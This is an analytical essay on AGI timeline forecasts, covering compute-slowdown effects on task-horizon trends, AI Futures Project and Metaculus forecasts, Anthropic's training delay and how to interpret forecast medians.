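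For the forecast, they used OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute, in which growth roughly follows the old trend until about 2028 and then slows. Models would then reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. An 80% success rate on those tasks would come seven years later than the old trend implied. The more demanding the milestone, the longer the delay, because more of the progress towards it has to happen after the slowdown. If returns to compute level off, the delay in reaching 50% success on week-long tasks grows from two years to seven.

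The assumption about experiments has become less plausible. It rules out AI speeding up research by supplying more labour. Whitfill and colleagues also tested the case where labour matters, and found that halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But they counted human staff, whose numbers had grown only 1.6-fold a year. METR has since found that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before without faster growth in training compute, which is hard to reconcile with strict proportionality.

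We can still use their method to see whose forecasts a slowdown would affect. Suppose the 50% horizon is 16 hours now, and the logarithm of compute grows half as fast from December 2028. The next milestone is a 50% horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours.

| Doubling time before the slowdown | One-year tasks with no slowdown | One-year tasks with the slowdown | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven months | January 2031 | Early 2033 | About two years |
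| Four months | April 2029 | August 2029 | Four months |

The same slowdown causes a delay six times as long on the slower trend. A chip shortage in 2029 should therefore add years to the forecast of someone who already expected slow progress, but it need not much worry someone who thinks AI is advancing quickly.

### "By 2030 or much later"

Some forecasters conclude that AGI will come either by about 2030 or much later. Spending, chips and electricity have all been multiplying, but they can't keep multiplying for much longer. If this growth doesn't produce AGI, progress will slow and the wait could be long.

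Costs suggest how soon the burst might end. If the power of the largest AI data centre kept doubling every ten months from about 1 GW today, and each gigawatt cost $38 billion, the largest data centre would cost about $200 billion in December 2028 and $1.1 trillion in December 2030. Analysts expect the big cloud companies to spend about $1.2 trillion on everything in 2028.

Even if spending on training stopped growing, better chips would still provide about 1.5 times as much compute each year for the same money. If methods also kept improving threefold a year, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year. A tenfold increase would then take 18 months, compared with about ten months at the old rate of 15-fold a year.

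As an invented example, suppose the gap to AGI is equally likely to be any size up to ten orders of magnitude. Growth of 15-fold a year closes 1.2 orders of magnitude annually, so the chance of reaching AGI is about 12% each year and 24% by December 2028. If growth then drops to threefold, the chance falls to about 5% a year, and the median date moves from early 2031 to mid-2034. Each year after the slowdown is less likely to bring AGI than each year before it, but there are many more of those later years.

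Eli Lifland, another AI Futures forecaster, published a distribution with this shape in December 2025. He gave an automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The probability rises 40 percentage points in the five years after mid-2027, then takes more than fifty years to rise another 40. He has since moved his dates much earlier.

Several things could weaken the argument. AI might earn enough to pay for continued growth, which Anthropic's twelvefold rise in quarterly revenue over a year makes slightly more plausible, although chip factories and power stations would also have to keep up. A method that needs little compute could arrive after spending stops growing. If the missing piece is an idea, the end of the spending boom is little help in predicting when someone will have it. The most recent short forecasts depend on a further possibility, that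 AI takes over the research and methods improve faster just as the growth in chips slows.

### The newest forecast from the AI Futures Project

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on November 10, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. They forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, meaning AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

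They tried several methods, which gave these dates for the AI researcher:

- Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste gave July or September 2027.
- Extending the share of Anthropic's research that Claude does gave late 2027.
- Extending employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028.
- The group's full model, restricted to simulations that matched METR's estimate of the present speed-up, gave a median of February 2027.

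The dates are close together, but much of the evidence behind them comes from one company. The February date is particularly fragile. Three months earlier, even the version of the model with Kokotajlo's aggressive assumptions gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as METR's figures implied. Restricting the model to matching simulations therefore discards at least 96% of that version's runs and keeps those with unusually fast settings, which naturally produce fast progress afterwards. Lifland and colleagues looked for why their model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusion. The model's failure is a good reason to take METR's evidence seriously, but it is also a reason to distrust the new dates.

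In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

The AI Futures Project explained in 2025 that, in most of its simulations, better software supplies more than half of the progress towards AGI. A shortage of chips therefore delays AGI less in its forecasts than in those of Whitfill and colleagues, whose model makes software progress depend on compute for experiments. The two models differ on whether that compute or research labour determines the pace of software progress, and this affects their dates more than any difference over how many chips companies will buy.

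A model with feedback can also count AI's help twice, by adding a speed-up to a trend that already includes it. The AI Futures Project corrected an error of this kind in August. Its code had treated current progress as roughly what people would have achieved without AI, then simulated a future in which AI did help, so the predicted dates were too early. To model AI's contribution separately, a forecaster has to start from an estimate of progress without AI.

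### What Anthropic's delay does to the date

On November 30, Amodei said Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks "to improve its security and alignment" (post reproduced in Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reported that the group's model gives a median effect on dangerous capabilities of two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low.

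Delaying the training run by 42 days sets Anthropic back only two or three days, because its research continues during the wait. The run can then begin with better methods than it would have had in November.

Keeping a finished model out of research causes a longer delay than starting a training run late, because it interrupts the feedback from better models to AI research each time a better model appears. Anthropic plans, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve AI capabilities. If it did this throughout the period of rapid progress, Lifland estimates, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. If that applied to every improvement from January 2027, which Lifland calls a generous assumption, it would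 delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months.

These estimates depend on the model's assumptions. If compute for experiments is the main limit on research, keeping AI researchers out of research for two weeks should matter less than Lifland expects.

In September, Amodei hoped that slowing down might give safety work "even an extra year or two", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. A delay of two or three days is less than 1% of a year. The six weeks may still be worthwhile for the security work Anthropic does in them, but they should not change anyone's AGI forecast.

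### What outsiders expect

Outsiders' forecasts range from next year to the next century.

| Who, and when they answered | What has to happen | Central forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | 2027 |
| Metaculus, early 2026 | A general AI system passes the site's tests | August 2032 to 2033 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
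| The same researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

The website Metaculus combines the predictions of many volunteers. A copy of one of its pages from early 2026, kept by Longterm Wiki, shows about 1,800 forecasters and a date of August 2032 for AGI. In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues give the site's forecast as about 2033, down from about 2070 in 2020. They point out that a forecasting site needs criteria it can check, which makes its version of AGI easier to reach than most people's.

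AI researchers answered the survey in 2023, before reasoning models existed, but it is often mistaken for new because a journal published it in October 2025. The median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. Nobody can say what the median would be now, but since it moved 13 years in one year, it has probably moved again.

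The gap between 2047 and 2116 is harder to explain. Full automation of labour takes longer because companies must adopt the machines after they are invented, but 69 years is a long time for adoption alone to take if the machines are better than people at everything. Much of the difference must come from how the question makes people think. Even when the definition stays the same, different wording can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. People tend to give different dates depending on whether a survey asks how likely something is by a given year or when it will reach a given probability.

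People have also long tended to predict that AGI is 15 to 25 years away, whatever the year, though Sarma and colleagues note that the evidence for this pattern comes from a limited set of predictions. The 2047 median, given in 2023, fits the pattern at 24 years away.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel avoids some of these problems by asking about narrower events. In 2025, a quarter of its experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave at most 30%. Claude helped to prove one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, in November. If that counts as AI solving it, a 30% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.49 and an 81% forecast gets 0.04 (lower is better). One event can't show which experts are right about AGI, but it is evidence that those who gave the lower chances underestimated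 AI in mathematics.

RAND's review reports that the central estimates from prediction markets and compute-based models fall in the 2030s, though it doesn't choose a date itself. Differing definitions explain only part of the gap between those estimates and the earlier dates that laboratory leaders forecast. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, working in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

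Outsiders' forecasts are also not always more cautious than developers'. The AI Futures Project, which sells no AI models, now expects fully automated AI research sooner than Hassabis expects AGI. The Metaculus figures date from before METR's assessment and the proofs of autumn 2026, so the difference between them and what Hassabis said in October partly reflects what happened in between.

### Reading a median

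A median is the date by which a forecaster thinks an event has a 50% chance of having happened. It is often neither the most likely year nor a deadline. People easily confuse the three, as the history of one scenario shows.

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a story in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. Kokotajlo had considered 2027 the single most likely year, but his median had already moved to 2028 by publication, according to *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten. When his forecast shifted to later dates that year, Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI "ain't actually coming in 2027". The AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that several newspapers had exaggerated the change by comparing the old most likely year with the new median.

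The forecast dates soon became earlier again. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The shift came partly from new data and partly from a change of judgement. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, he had lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. At his doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. By November, a year after Marcus had announced the postponement, the group was forecasting a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

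Medians that move this much make poor deadlines. *Enough about AI timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes people abandoning good projects that would peak in 2029 for worse ones that finish sooner, as if work done after the median date would not count. But a forecaster whose median is mid-2028 thinks there is an even chance that AGI will arrive later. On a distribution like Lifland's from 2025, it could be decades later.
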